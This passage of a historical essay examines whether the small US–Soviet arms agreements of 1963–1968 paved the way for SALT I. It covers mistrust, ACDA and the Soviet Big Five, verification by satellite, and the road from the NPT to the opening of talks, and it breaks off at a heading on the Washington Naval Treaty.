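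American officials had not been very trusting even before this. In January 1964, three months after the test ban came into force, the CIA reported that Khrushchev wanted to limit defence spending and put more money into the civilian economy. It expected this to soften the tone of Soviet policy without producing major concessions. The CIA's reading of Khrushchev's motives was fairly charitable, but it was based on his budget rather than his record of keeping agreements. Rusk thought the chances of solving problems with Moscow were modest.

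But the freeze had exceptions. Embassy officials called it "controlled" because Soviet leaders would still agree to things they considered overwhelmingly in their national interest. In 1966 the two governments signed agreements on cultural exchanges and civil aviation and made progress on the NPT. They concluded the Outer Space Treaty in January 1967, while the United States was still bombing North Vietnam. Kohler said Moscow agreed because it could not afford an arms race in space. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's historians thought the war had less direct effect on arms control than one might suppose, probably because it did not involve nuclear weapons.

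A gradualist could take this as evidence that earlier agreements had made negotiations strong enough to survive a war. That may be partly true of the diplomats, who kept meeting. But if the embassy was right about the exceptions, Soviet leaders were choosing agreements by national interest, which fits both rival views. The Outer Space Treaty also required little of either side. It shows that two hostile governments could still agree where their interests coincided, but gradualists need more than that to explain a limit on missiles.

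### Did mistrust prevent agreement?

Larson makes a stronger claim for trust in *Anatomy of Mistrust*, where she considers it necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, for states to cooperate on security. She examines five periods of the Cold War and concludes that American leaders often refused Soviet offers to negotiate because they feared a trap. Her periods include the Kennedy administration and the détente of the 1970s but leave out most of the Johnson years, when the two governments completed the Outer Space Treaty and the NPT.

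The Joint Chiefs accepted the test ban while expecting the Soviet Union to cheat if it safely could, which casts doubt on the idea that trust is necessary. A defender of Larson could reply that trust need not mean believing in the other side's good character. One explanation in her article is that prudent leaders consider whether the other side has an interest in keeping an agreement, as well as its reputation for doing so. In that sense, Washington could trust Moscow to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. But Wheeler's objection to GRIT also applies to this kind of trust, because such trust does not extend to missiles, where a government has more to gain from cheating.

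Larson defines a missed opportunity as a case in which both sides would have preferred at least one available agreement to none. The best candidate in this period is a complete test ban. During the deadlock over inspections, Khrushchev claimed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had privately proposed two or three inspections a year, the number Moscow was offering. Kennedy denied it. If Khrushchev believed this, he had made a difficult concession only to see the Americans ask for more. He withdrew the offer when the Moscow talks began in July 1963.

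Two years later ACDA told the Committee of Principals that three inspections would now give as much assurance as seven had in 1963. This brought ACDA close to Khrushchev's old position without, in its view, accepting more risk. The Joint Chiefs opposed the idea anyway. They were pessimistic about American detection and also tended to question whether a complete ban was militarily desirable. Mistrust may have kept the two governments apart in early 1963, but more trust would not have removed the Chiefs' doubts about the military value of a ban.

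Bowen (2021), in *Getting Your Message Across*, suggests another reason why trust may not have accumulated. He studies nine Soviet attempts at reassurance, none of them between 1963 and 1968, and argues that American officials believed Soviet leaders who visibly risked their own political position, for example by going against their military. Khrushchev took such risks, and American analysts thought that opposition to his preference for consumer goods over military programmes had contributed to his fall in October 1964. If Bowen is right, the trust that such a leader earns is trust in him personally, and Kohler expected the new leaders to be less enthusiastic about finding common interests with the United States. Kennedy had been killed less than eleven months earlier, so whatever trust the two men had built had little time to spread to the officials who would later negotiate SALT.

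## What SALT inherited in staff, procedures and verification

Many of the officials who had worked on the test ban kept their jobs after Kennedy and Khrushchev had gone. Offices and files can survive a change of leader even if personal trust does not. A gradualist who gives up trust as an explanation can therefore still argue that the small agreements left SALT with trained people, working procedures and a way of checking compliance. The argument holds for each of these only if it came from the small agreements and the SALT negotiators used it.

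### ACDA and the Committee of Principals

The main American organisations were older than the agreements. Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) in September 1961, almost two years before the Hotline memorandum, and the Committee of Principals is older still. The agreements could at most have kept these bodies busy and raised their standing, as they probably did for ACDA. ACDA's historians considered the NPT the main arms control achievement of the Johnson years and said that the agency had taken the leading role in negotiating it. Without an agreement to show for its first seven years, ACDA might have struggled to keep its place in Washington.

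ACDA also had files useful for SALT. Its staff compiled a classified collection of American and Soviet statements on strategic limits from December 1966 to July 1969, and a survey of Soviet policy on missiles and bombers from 1962 to 1968. Their bibliography listed papers on the 1964 freeze and on the preparations for SALT under a single heading. This grouping makes sense because the freeze that ACDA drafted after Khrushchev's fall already contained much of the 1972 bargain. Although that proposal never left Washington, it was the closest precursor of SALT I in these files, closer than any of the four agreements.

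William Foster, ACDA's first director, was arguing for limits on ABMs even before the freeze offer. In *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, the former Soviet negotiator Yuri Nazarkin (2021) quotes Dobrynin's memory of a lunch with Foster on 16 January 1964. Foster said both countries could give up building a major ABM system, which he thought would cost at least $15 billion to $20 billion. Soviet leaders were not interested, because they had already started to build one around Moscow and regarded defence as moral and offence as immoral.

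Foster was gone by the time SALT opened, and the U.S. State Department records that his deputy, Adrian Fisher, left in March 1969. In June the new director, Gerard Smith, who wanted to avoid a "circus", sent the secretary of state a paper on where to hold the talks. According to the Office of the Historian, he preferred Washington and Moscow, then Vienna, then Geneva, and last Helsinki, where the two governments opened the talks. Diplomats had argued about the test ban, the freeze and the NPT in Geneva for most of the decade, but Smith evidently saw little advantage in that.

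The Committee of Principals did not carry over into SALT. Kissinger recalls that General Andrew Goodpaster largely designed a new set of interdepartmental groups between Nixon's election and his inauguration, in consultation with former President Eisenhower. Kissinger chaired the group for arms control, the Verification Panel, which met more than fifty times in Nixon's first term. The Panel did much the same job as the Committee, but the White House ran it, whereas the secretary of state had chaired the Committee. Historians at the U.S. Department of Defense write that every agency with a stake in SALT also had its own committee or task force for the talks.

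### Veterans and newcomers

There was more continuity among the staff. In 2000 the Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland (CISSM) and the Brookings Institution gathered former officials to discuss how the National Security Council (NSC) had handled arms control. The transcript, *Arms Control Policy and the National Security Council* (2001), includes details of their careers.

| Official | Before SALT | During SALT I |
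|---|---|---|
| Raymond Garthoff | Coordinated arms control matters at the State Department, 1961–67 | Executive officer and senior adviser to the delegation |
| Spurgeon Keeny | Assistant to the president's science adviser from 1958; NSC staff from 1963 | Assistant director of ACDA for science and technology |
| David Aaron | Worked on the NPT at the State Department | ACDA staff; worked on the talks |
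| Morton Halperin | Advised the Pentagon on arms control, including the test ban | NSC staff for nine months in 1969 |
| Philip Odeen | Worked at the Pentagon, with little involvement in arms control | Head of program analysis on the NSC staff from 1971 |

Aaron's career supports the gradualist view, since he went from one of the small agreements to SALT. Garthoff's is more ambiguous because he had already worked on arms control at the CIA under Eisenhower. He brought experience of the 1960s to the delegation, but he would have had some expertise without it. Paul Nitze, who joined the delegation after serving as Johnson's deputy secretary of defence, had more experience of debates about strategic forces than of the small agreements.

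Kissinger's staff seem to have had less of this background. Odeen remembered working on arms control on that staff with Helmut Sonnenfeldt and William Hyland, and Sonnenfeldt had spent the 1960s running the State Department's research on the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. These are only a few careers, and the organisers chose people for their knowledge of the NSC, not to represent everyone who worked on SALT, but they suggest that veterans of the earlier talks were more common in the delegation than among the people preparing Nixon's decisions.

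Clearwater (1999), in *Johnson, McNamara, and the Birth of SALT and the ABM Treaty 1963-1969*, credits the move towards strategic arms control mainly to Johnson and McNamara personally rather than to institutions. He argues that without McNamara and his team there would have been no progress until "possibly the 1970s". He also finds that Johnson's officials did all the theoretical and preparatory work for the talks, and that many of them also worked under Nixon.

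Some of this emphasis may come from his sources. The archive catalogue AIM25 lists interviews with McNamara, Rusk, Nitze, Fisher and other senior officials among his research papers, and such people are likely to remember decisions as the work of individuals. His counterfactual is also a weaker claim than it sounds, because SALT opened only six weeks before the 1970s began. Without McNamara, the talks might have started just a little later, though probably with much less preparation.

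Even if Clearwater is entirely right, his account gives gradualists less support than they might expect. He treats the approaching deployment of ABM systems as the immediate reason for seeking talks, and a new weapon can prompt talks with or without a test ban. Nixon's team inherited preparations for strategic talks that Johnson had failed to start. This shows that failed negotiations can leave useful work behind, not that small agreements made strategic limits possible.

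### A commission created for SALT

The Soviet side had much less to inherit. The fullest account of its decisions is *The Big Five* (1995), by Aleksandr Savel'yev and General Nikolai Detinov, who both took part in making them from 1969 and relied mainly on their own experience. Cant also interviewed Detinov for *The Development of the SS-20* (1998), a thesis on Soviet defence decisions that uses the book extensively.

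When SALT opened, Soviet leaders were still making policy case by case, sending instructions to each ministry. As reports began to arrive from Helsinki, it became clear that someone would have to reconcile the agencies' views. In November 1969, the month the talks began, the leadership authorised a Politburo commission to supervise them. Dmitri Ustinov, the party secretary responsible for defence, chaired it. The other members were the defence minister, the foreign minister, the head of the KGB, the chairman of the Military-Industrial Commission and, briefly, the president of the Academy of Sciences. The commission became known as the Big Five, although it had six members at first.

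The commission worked by consensus, so any agency could veto a proposal. The defence and foreign ministries drafted the delegation's instructions, and the Politburo nearly always approved the result. As the ABM negotiations became more technical, Ustinov brought in experts from the agencies. They became a permanent working group, known as the Five, after the 1974 Vladivostok summit.

So SALT created this system, and later negotiators inherited it. Luxembourg Forum's *Salutary Effect of Openness* describes both bodies working on START I, the 1991 treaty that reduced strategic arms. As gradualists say, organisations accumulated experience from one agreement to the next, but in Moscow this began with a large agreement, SALT.

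There was some continuity at a lower level. The Foreign Ministry's International Organisations Department prepared the ministry's share of the first SALT papers, and its deputy head, Oleg Grinevsky, joined the delegation. In April 1969 he had taken part in technical talks with the Americans on peaceful nuclear explosions, a subject that came up under both the test ban and the NPT. But after the second round of SALT the ministry gave the work to a new United States desk. Cant writes that the impetus of the Partial Test Ban persisted through Vietnam and the invasion of Czechoslovakia. However, the Soviet offices he describes were mostly products of SALT, and he considers parity essential for Soviet participation.

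Soviet diplomats also knew little about the weapons. *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust* (Savranskaya and Welch, 1994) is a transcript of a 1994 meeting in Georgia between former officials from both countries. Dobrynin said there that his side had never volunteered a figure for its nuclear arms. It waited for the American figure and then accepted or adjusted it. It used the American names for the weapons too. In another session, which the National Security Archive has published, he complained that nobody would take the diplomats to an airfield to see the bombers they were negotiating about. He thought the commission "did a great service to us".

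Members of the American delegation noticed the same secrecy. One of them asked a Soviet delegate who had flown the bomber NATO called the Bear what its Russian name was, and the delegate answered "Medved", the Russian for bear. General Nikolai Ogarkov reproached the Americans for discussing sensitive matters in front of the civilians in his own delegation.

Dobrynin admitted that he was exaggerating, and much of the conference concerned the later 1970s. But if Soviet diplomats still knew so little then, they cannot have learned much about missiles from the agreements of 1963–1968. They did not need to, because they could negotiate a telegraph link, a ban on tests in the air or a rule about weapons in orbit without knowing how many missiles their country had.

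The two delegations did not begin with a common agenda. The Soviet diplomat Roland Timerbaev, whom Nazarkin quotes, recalled that Washington mainly wanted to limit defences and Moscow wanted to limit offensive weapons. They took a year and a half to agree to do both. Sokov (2019), in *US-Soviet Arms Control During Détente*, partly credits the NPT talks for a more cooperative atmosphere between the two governments. But he argues that from 1969 onwards they negotiated without a common theory of strategic stability, beyond some general ideas, and had to improvise each agreement. He makes an exception for the link between offence and defence, which the Soviets never abandoned once the Americans had persuaded them of it. This limits how much experts in the two countries could have agreed on before SALT.

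### Verification without inspectors

Verification is a more promising case for the gradualists, because SALT I, like the earlier agreements, does without inspectors. The Partial Test Ban covers only tests that each party could detect from outside, and it has no article on verification. The Outer Space Treaty allows visits to bases on the Moon but provides no means of checking what a satellite in orbit is carrying. The NPT requires inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons. By 1968 the two powers had therefore accepted three treaties without admitting each other's inspectors to their territory.

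Satellite reconnaissance developed separately. The United States recovered its first satellite film of Soviet territory in August 1960, almost three years before the test ban, and the Soviet Union had photographic satellites by 1962. Soviet diplomats at the UN were then trying to outlaw intelligence satellites. They dropped the demand in 1963, presumably because the Soviet Union now also had something to lose from a ban.

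Not everyone in Washington was willing to rely on satellites, even once they were tolerated. In 1964 Bundy and ACDA were ready to rely on them for some strategic limits. But when the administration was considering strategic talks in 1967, the Joint Chiefs objected to verifying an agreement by national intelligence alone. By then the test ban had been in force for more than three years. If it had made American officials comfortable with treaties without inspectors, it should have reassured the Chiefs, since they had studied the risks of cheating carefully in 1963.

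Their position was reasonable, however, because a precedent from the test ban, where they thought cheating would do little harm, was not much help with a missile treaty, where cheating might be dangerous. The Chiefs' conditions for supporting the test ban included better detection of violations, so that treaty probably encouraged work on sensors. But those sensors detected nuclear explosions and could not count missile silos.

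SALT I was the first treaty to include this kind of verification in its text. The negotiators called it "national technical means", which let both governments avoid mentioning spy satellites. The United States did not officially admit to having such satellites until 1978. The Outer Space Treaty had left reconnaissance satellites free to pass over other countries. SALT I also forbade each side to blind the other's satellites or to start hiding its own silos, though neither had to change its existing construction practices.

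The table separates what SALT I owed to earlier agreements from what it owed to satellites.

| Feature of SALT I | Contribution of the earlier agreements | Contribution of satellites |
|---|---|---|
| No inspectors | Precedents, but for matters where cheating would do less harm | The ability to count missile silos from orbit |
| Limits on launchers, not warheads | None | Photographs that showed silos but not the number of warheads on a missile |
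| No interference with satellites | Reconnaissance from orbit remained legal | Both sides had satellites to protect |
| Standing Consultative Commission | None | Photographs of doubtful activity that called for an explanation |

Satellites could have counted silos without the earlier treaties, and both governments would still have had a reason to protect them because both depended on them. They might have taken longer to settle whether spying from orbit was legal. The precedents would hardly have helped if there had been no satellites, because Washington would have asked for inspectors and Moscow would probably have refused them, as it did in 1964.

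Relying on satellites also had a drawback. In *The Control Agenda*, the historian Matthew Ambrose lists "weak or passive means of verification" among the features of the whole SALT period. *H-Diplo Roundtable XX-20 on Matthew J. Ambrose. The Control Agenda* (Kaufman, Granieri and colleagues, 2019) discusses his argument that this approach lasted until the early 1980s. The Standing Consultative Commission also lasted, and it gave ACDA more work. When a U.S. Senate committee examined the Commission in 1979, the American commissioner who testified came from ACDA.

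### The private channel of 1971

Kissinger and Dobrynin, rather than the delegations and their staffs, resolved the main deadlock in SALT in May 1971. Kissinger says that their private channel also settled how to count missile submarines, a year later in Moscow. If the experience of the 1960s lay mainly with ACDA and the delegation, the White House bypassed it when it should have mattered most.

Kissinger himself gives the institutions more credit. He estimates that at least 90 percent of the SALT negotiations, and nearly all of those on ABMs, went through the NSC system and the official negotiators. By his account, he and Dobrynin stepped in when the two governments or the American agencies were stuck, and Nixon then chose from options the system had already prepared. Kissinger was answering the charge that he had negotiated alone, so he had a motive to estimate high. His figure also measures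 only the amount of work, and the remaining tenth included the decision to pair an ABM treaty with limits on offensive arms. David Tal, a reviewer in the roundtable, thinks that even Ambrose understates the importance of the private channel.

Kissinger is probably right that he could not have worked out the details without help. But he says the help came from the Verification Panel and similar groups, which the Nixon administration had created. He also recalls that the channel worked best while the agencies did not know about it. Once they realised that he would break any deadlock, they took extreme positions and left him to make the concessions.

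The Soviet government, like the American, turned to a small group close to its leaders when it had to make the central compromise. By Cant's account, the Big Five seldom met during SALT I because the delegation held to its opening position. By May 1971 Soviet leaders recognised that they would have to change it, and the Politburo set up a special commission, again under Ustinov, which existed for only a few months. The commission recommended limits on strategic arms together with controls on ABMs. Detinov considered SALT I largely the product of this commission, not of the Big Five.

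Dobrynin did link the channel to the earlier period. He had been ambassador in Washington since 1962 and had heard Foster's case against ABMs seven years before he and Kissinger agreed that a treaty should limit them.

### The small agreements of September 1971

SALT also produced small agreements of its own. The delegations set up working groups on the Hotline and on nuclear accidents, and the governments signed an agreement on each subject on 30 September 1971.

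The Hotline agreement added two satellite circuits, one American and one Soviet, to a link that had depended on cables and radio. Under the accidents agreement, each government agreed to keep improving its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons. Each also had to notify the other immediately of any unexplained nuclear incident that could create a risk of war, and to give advance notice of missile launches beyond its territory in the other's direction.

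In 1962 Moscow declined a proposal for advance notice of major military movements. The notice it accepted in 1971 was much narrower, so Moscow had not simply changed its mind. By then the two governments were also meeting regularly to discuss strategic arms, so they could hand a limited technical problem to a working group without opening a separate negotiation.

A gradualist can fairly reply that the delegations could not have improved the Hotline if the two governments had not set it up in 1963. That shows one small agreement leading to another with SALT's help, but it does not show that the Hotline helped SALT. The dates alone are misleading, because the two governments signed the September 1971 agreements almost eight months before SALT I. Anyone who did not know that these agreements came out of the SALT talks would naturally take them for steps towards SALT I.

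## From the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the opening of SALT, 1966–1969

The NPT is more closely linked to SALT than any other small agreement. On 1 July 1968, at the treaty's signing ceremony, Johnson announced that the two governments would soon discuss limits on strategic arms. The letters behind that announcement show who proposed what and when, and a few Soviet papers from the same summer give some idea of what Moscow wanted.

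### The first exchanges

Moscow privately raised strategic arms limits while the NPT talks were still deadlocked over the Multilateral Force. In *On Libya, Antimissile Defense, as Well as Other Autobiographical Events*, the Soviet diplomat Timerbaev (2023) writes that on 18 March 1966 Dobrynin was instructed to find out whether Washington would limit ABMs as part of a package with offensive weapons. Foster was unenthusiastic about the package. In December Dobrynin told Llewellyn Thompson, who was about to return to Moscow as ambassador, that the Soviet government was interested in an understanding on both kinds of weapon.

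By then Washington had a reason to seek an agreement quickly. McNamara had told reporters in November 1966 that the Soviet Union was starting to deploy ABMs. In January 1967 Johnson asked Congress for money for a limited American system in case he could not get an agreement, and on 21 January he wrote to Kosygin to propose talks. According to the Office of the Historian, Kosygin replied on 27 February that he was prepared to continue the exchange of views, and Johnson made this public on 2 March.

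American officials linked these talks to the NPT from the start, but mainly saw them as a way to help the treaty. *Missile Cut Wanted* (1967), in the New Zealand newspaper Press, reported that Rusk told Dobrynin an ABM race would be regrettable just as the two countries seemed to be nearing agreement on non-proliferation. Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, suggested to Dobrynin that curbing the strategic arms race might encourage other countries to join the treaty. If that was right, strategic limits would make the small agreement easier to reach, the reverse of what gradualists claim.

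### Kosygin and missile defence

Kosygin publicly defended ABMs at a London news conference on 9 February 1967, where he said that a defensive system prevents people from being killed and does not cause an arms race. Six days later, according to a press report in the CIA's files, *Pravda* gave a softer account of the same remarks, saying that Kosygin had declared his government ready to discuss how to avert a new race in offensive and defensive weapons.

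Kosygin was more forthcoming with the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, and his foreign secretary. According to a record of their conversation in the National Security Archive (1967), he said he fully understood the view that one side's defences stimulate the other to build new offensive weapons, but the philosophy behind it astounded him. As he saw it, Johnson and McNamara wanted to give up ABMs and develop offensive weapons because these were cheaper, whereas the Soviet Union would like a programme for renouncing nuclear weapons altogether.

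Kosygin heard the same argument at Glassboro in June, from McNamara, over a crowded lunch that broke up before McNamara had finished. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)* notes that Kosygin was "still shocked" that afternoon by the claim that offensive weapons cost less than defensive ones, and thought the Americans were taking a commercial approach. He also believed they wanted to discuss only defences. Johnson assured him more than once that they did not, and repeatedly asked when and where McNamara could meet Soviet representatives. Kosygin said he would have to consult Moscow.

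The argument was less new to Kosygin than The Foreign Service Journal suggests, since he had summarised its basic idea to the British four months earlier. He seems to have found it more objectionable than unfamiliar, which would explain why presenting it better did not produce a date for talks.

### Why Moscow waited

In March 1967 Thompson proposed opening talks in Moscow on 12 April, but Gromyko never replied. The Americans tried again in September, after Glassboro, and Johnson wrote to Kosygin once more on 22 January 1968. The Soviet government did not agree to talks until the end of June 1968.

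Soviet officials usually blamed the wars in Vietnam and the Middle East. The *Summary* of relations under Johnson by the State Department's Office of the Historian reports that Kosygin doubted at Glassboro that much was possible on arms while both regions were in turmoil. Dobrynin later said that Moscow would keep relations in "low key" as long as the Vietnam war lasted. This explanation was probably sincere but incomplete, because the war did not stop the NPT. Rusk and Gromyko discussed non-proliferation at Glassboro on the day Johnson and Kosygin first met there, and two months later the two governments submitted identical drafts of the treaty at Geneva. Moscow also agreed to arms talks while the fighting in Vietnam continued, although peace negotiations had opened in Paris by then.

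The Soviet military was another obstacle. In August 1967 a Soviet diplomat told an American official that opponents of an agreement could raise all kinds of technical arguments that a diplomat could not dispute. The American, whose notes are at the National Security Archive (1967), took these opponents to be the armed forces and gathered that the Soviet government had debated the matter at length. The diplomat also thought it had been a mistake to have McNamara speak to a large group at Glassboro, because he was much more convincing in private.

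Gromyko gave a third reason at the end of February 1967, complaining to Thompson that Washington was using "stability" as an excuse to preserve the existing strategic situation. He had a point. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, its deputy director, Adrian Fisher, argued to the Committee of Principals two weeks later that a freeze would leave the United States with a clear lead in ICBMs, though he expected the Soviet Union to keep its advantage in ABMs and shorter-range missiles. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wanted to maintain superiority, but McNamara doubted that anyone could define it.

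The Principals agreed to invite the Soviets without settling what to propose to them. Thompson's message promised that Washington would not try to freeze an advantage for either side, but McNamara was still claiming "superiority" in September, when he announced a light ABM system directed mainly against China. ACDA had tried to get the word taken out of his speech and had warned that deploying ABMs would set back non-proliferation and might endanger the Partial Test Ban. The existing agreements gave ACDA grounds for objecting, but the administration went ahead anyway.

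### Article VI

The two powers wanted a treaty against proliferation that committed them to nothing definite about their own weapons. The demand for a disarmament article came from countries that would have to forgo nuclear weapons:

- Sweden proposed parallel negotiations on a complete test ban, a halt to the production of chemical and biological weapons, and an end to making fissile material for weapons.
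- India said that an end to fissile material production was crucial.
- West Germany, Japan and Italy objected to a permanent treaty unless the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. Italy and Japan suggested that a party should be free to leave if there was none within five years. Rusk and Foster told the Italian ambassador that Moscow would not accept this.

According to the National Security Archive, the joint US–Soviet draft of August 1967 still had no article on nuclear disarmament, only a statement of intention in the preamble. That autumn Burma, India and Romania asked for concrete measures, and the United States and the Soviet Union refused. They also found a milder Mexican amendment not quite acceptable, because it mentioned a complete test ban. They accepted an obligation to "pursue negotiations in good faith". The final text added that the arms race should end "at an early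 date" but did not specify the date.

The journalist Fred Kaplan has called it "amazing that anyone ever took [Article VI] seriously". The article names no weapon, and a government could satisfy its wording by holding talks without conceding anything.

In May 1968 Washington tried to strengthen the article by proposing that it mention the limitation and reduction of strategic missiles, which would have written something like SALT into the NPT. Moscow refused, even though its deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, had just spoken favourably of such limits at the UN. Moscow wanted an obligation to negotiate a complete ban on nuclear weapons, which Washington refused. About five weeks after the Soviet refusal, Kosygin agreed to announce talks. Soviet leaders were evidently willing to negotiate about missiles but unwilling to make those negotiations an obligation to other countries.

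Article VI was not yet binding when SALT began, because the NPT did not enter into force until 5 March 1970. If the article influenced the decision to open talks, it did so as a political promise that other governments could hold the two powers to.

### The announcement of 1 July 1968

In the spring of 1968 American officials disagreed about how to approach Moscow again. The diplomat Charles Bohlen wanted to propose a ban on new fixed missile launchers and a limit on ABMs. Foster thought the Soviets would see this as heavily weighted in Washington's favour. Johnson wrote to Kosygin on 2 May but left out the details. The table lists the letters that followed, as dated by the Office of the Historian, alongside the progress of the treaty.

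| 1968 | NPT | Strategic arms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 May | The UN General Assembly is debating the treaty | Johnson proposes announcing talks during the debate |
| 20 May | The debate continues | Kuznetsov says Moscow is prepared to exchange views on limits |
| 23 May | The two delegations agree on final changes to the text | Moscow has refused to name strategic missiles in Article VI |
| 12 June | The General Assembly commends the treaty by 95 votes to 4 | Johnson tells the Assembly that he urgently wants early talks |
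| 21 June | | Kosygin hopes for a more concrete exchange "before long" |
| 22 June | | Johnson proposes a joint announcement on 1 July |
| 27 June | | Kosygin accepts, and Gromyko tells the Supreme Soviet that Moscow is ready |
| 1 July | 62 countries sign the treaty | Johnson announces the talks |

The announcement was clearly timed to the signing of the NPT. The US administration wanted the Senate to approve the treaty before adjourning in August, and ACDA's historians say this made it necessary to sign by 1 July.

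The treaty is much less likely to have caused the decision to talk. Moscow had sounded out Washington on a package in March 1966, well before the two powers agreed on the main articles of the NPT. Johnson had also asked for talks at least four times between January 1967 and January 1968, before there was a treaty to sign, and he would presumably have asked again in 1968 without one.

The letters of June suggest that the treaty, besides providing an occasion for the announcement, may have brought it forward by some weeks or months. Kosygin took seven weeks to answer Johnson's letter of 2 May, and then answered with a vague "before long". When Johnson offered him a definite day, 1 July, he accepted within a week. His government can hardly have changed its mind about ABMs in that time, so it had probably decided in principle already. But without a fixed date, "before long" might have meant the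 autumn. Moscow still gave the announcement less prominence than Washington did. Kosygin made no matching statement, and the Soviet government listed strategic limits third in a nine-point memorandum on disarmament.

A Soviet letter from August gives the gradualists better support. In *Text of letter from Chairman of the USSR Council of Minister*, Kosygin (1968) proposed starting the talks in Geneva on 30 September, immediately after a conference of states without nuclear weapons, and announcing the date on about 22 August, a week before the conference opened. Both powers had worried for two years that the conference would make demands on them, and a date for strategic talks would have given them something to show the delegates. This suggests that the bargain behind the NPT still put pressure on Moscow after the signing. Here too, though, the pressure affected the timetable, and Kosygin does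 not explain in the letter why Moscow wanted talks.

Observers at the time offered other explanations. In a broadcast on the day of the announcement, *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity*, Downs (1968) argued that Moscow's new military strength explained both its signature of the NPT and its agreement to talks. He inferred the Soviet general staff's views from history. Helmut Sonnenfeldt, who joined Kissinger's staff, wrote in January 1969 that Soviet motives had been complex but probably included a wish to influence American decisions on new weapons. In 1968 Washington was developing its ABM system, and that August a committee under Rusk agreed that MIRV flight tests should go ahead on schedule.

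### Czechoslovakia

By mid-August the two governments had almost everything they needed to begin talks. Johnson had approved, for planning purposes, an American position that would freeze the number of land-based launchers and missile submarines, ban mobile missiles and allow equal numbers of ABMs at fixed sites. It would rely on national technical means for verification if necessary, and it did not limit MIRVs or aircraft. Rusk had also suggested a joint commission to deal with doubtful cases, much like the one SALT I later created.

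The Soviet leadership approved Kosygin's letter on 18 August, according to the CPSU Politburo's *On Cde. A.N. Kosygin’s Answer to Johnson’s Letter from 30 July 1968* (1968). The next day Moscow invited Johnson to Leningrad in early October. The White House planned to announce the visit on 21 August, but Soviet and allied troops entered Czechoslovakia the night before.

About two months later the CIA's *Politics in the Soviet Politburo and the Czech Crisis* (1968), by its own description a speculative essay, treated Kosygin and Brezhnev as symbols of conflicting tendencies in the leadership. But the Politburo as a whole had endorsed the talks two days before the invasion, so it is unlikely that Kosygin favoured them and was overruled. Five years of small agreements and the prospect of a large one did not stop Soviet leaders from invading. They may have expected Washington to overlook the invasion,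 or they may have thought Czechoslovakia more important than the talks.

The invasion did not end either side's interest in talks. The Joint Chiefs blocked consultations with allies in September, and Washington never formally answered the proposal for 30 September. But on 16 September Rostow gave Dobrynin a statement of principles for a possible summit. One principle was that the two powers' efforts to restrain other countries would be more credible if they showed they were willing to limit their own missiles. Moscow accepted it. By mid-November Rostow thought the Soviets were "clearly ready to go", for reasons similar to Washington's, including creating good conditions for the NPT.

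The two governments could resume so quickly partly because they already had a public commitment, a venue and an American position that needed little more work. But most of this came from preparing for strategic talks rather than from the earlier agreements.

### Nixon's delay

Nixon's election in November ended the plan for a summit. He let Moscow know he objected, and the Soviet leaders preferred to wait for the new administration. Clark Clifford, McNamara's successor, had urged Johnson to go ahead because "it could be a year before a Nixon team is ready to do this". SALT opened almost exactly a year later. Thirteen and a half months passed between Kosygin's proposed date and the first session in Helsinki, fewer than four of them under Johnson and about ten under Nixon. The invasion made the delay possible by pushing the talks past an American election, but it explains only part of the delay's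 length.

Moscow approached the incoming Nixon administration through Boris Sedov, a KGB officer working as a counsellor at the Soviet embassy. Sedov had met Kissinger in December, and on 2 January 1969 he called on him again and read out a fourteen-point message. One point was a promise that Soviet leaders would do their utmost to solve some important disarmament problems and secure ratification of the NPT. Others concerned reaching agreements gradually and the need to develop "mutual trust". The message also included a warning that the Soviet Union could and would match any new American build-up. Kissinger's notes of the meeting are in *Soviet Union, January 1969–October 1970*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian.

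This is the most gradualist language in the Soviet documents, but it was meant to win over a new president, and it describes trust as something the two governments still had to develop. Kissinger asked whether the sentence on the NPT referred to American ratification or to joint pressure on other countries, and Sedov said both. When Sedov turned to strategic talks, Kissinger told him that Nixon first wanted to see more progress in Vietnam and the Middle East. At Glassboro, Kosygin had given the same two conflicts as reasons for delay.

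Sonnenfeldt's paper of 14 January gave more practical reasons for waiting. He found the general case for talks persuasive, but thought the administration should first assess the strategic balance for itself and consult its European allies, particularly the West Germans. They wanted assurance that a deal would not ignore the Soviet weapons aimed at Western Europe. These reasons had little to do with whether Moscow had kept its earlier agreements.

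The United States and the Soviet Union ratified the NPT on the same day, 24 November 1969, a week after SALT opened. A Soviet negotiator had told Foster privately that Moscow would not ratify until West Germany did, but Moscow ratified four days before West Germany signed.

### How the three views fit these events

Gradualists can explain the July 1968 announcement and the attention both governments paid to countries without nuclear weapons. They have more trouble explaining the fifteen months after Thompson's invitation of March 1967. Negotiators completed most of the NPT in that time, but Moscow would not set a date for strategic talks. If progress on a small agreement made a large one easier, some sign of it should have appeared then. In April 1968, nearly five years after the Partial Test Ban, the US Joint Chiefs still insisted on overall superiority in strategic forces.

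Parity explains Gromyko's complaint about "stability" and Moscow's willingness to talk once its forces had nearly caught up. It also explains why, in the autumn of 1968, Moscow added "equal security" and no military advantage for either side to Rostow's principles. The Pentagon wanted to remove the word "equal" in case it meant equal numbers, and officials settled for a promise that security would be "assured equally for both sides". So the two governments were close to talks before Washington was comfortable with the idea of parity. The soundings of March 1966 are harder to explain this way, because the Soviet Union was then still well behind. Moscow may have hoped for deep American cuts, as it had in Gromyko's earlier plan, but the parity-and-cost view alone would not lead us to expect the offer. It also cannot explain why the announcement came on 1 July.

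The NPT is the strongest case for the common-cause view. At a press conference in London, Kosygin said West Germany must sign "whether she wants this or not", according to the translation sent in *US Department of State Airgram CA-6579 to US Embassy Moscow* (1967). Moscow's strong interest in getting West Germany to sign explains why it kept negotiating the treaty through the Vietnam war and for a time made its own ratification depend on Bonn's. But if the same interest had been driving SALT, Moscow should have been as eager for strategic talks in 1967 as it was for the treaty. Instead it pressed ahead with the NPT and left Thompson's invitation unanswered. West Germany had still not signed the NPT when SALT opened.

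## Limits without first steps, and first steps without limits

The US–Soviet record alone is not enough to show whether small agreements are necessary or sufficient for limits on a rival's most important weapons, but other rivalries offer a rough check.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

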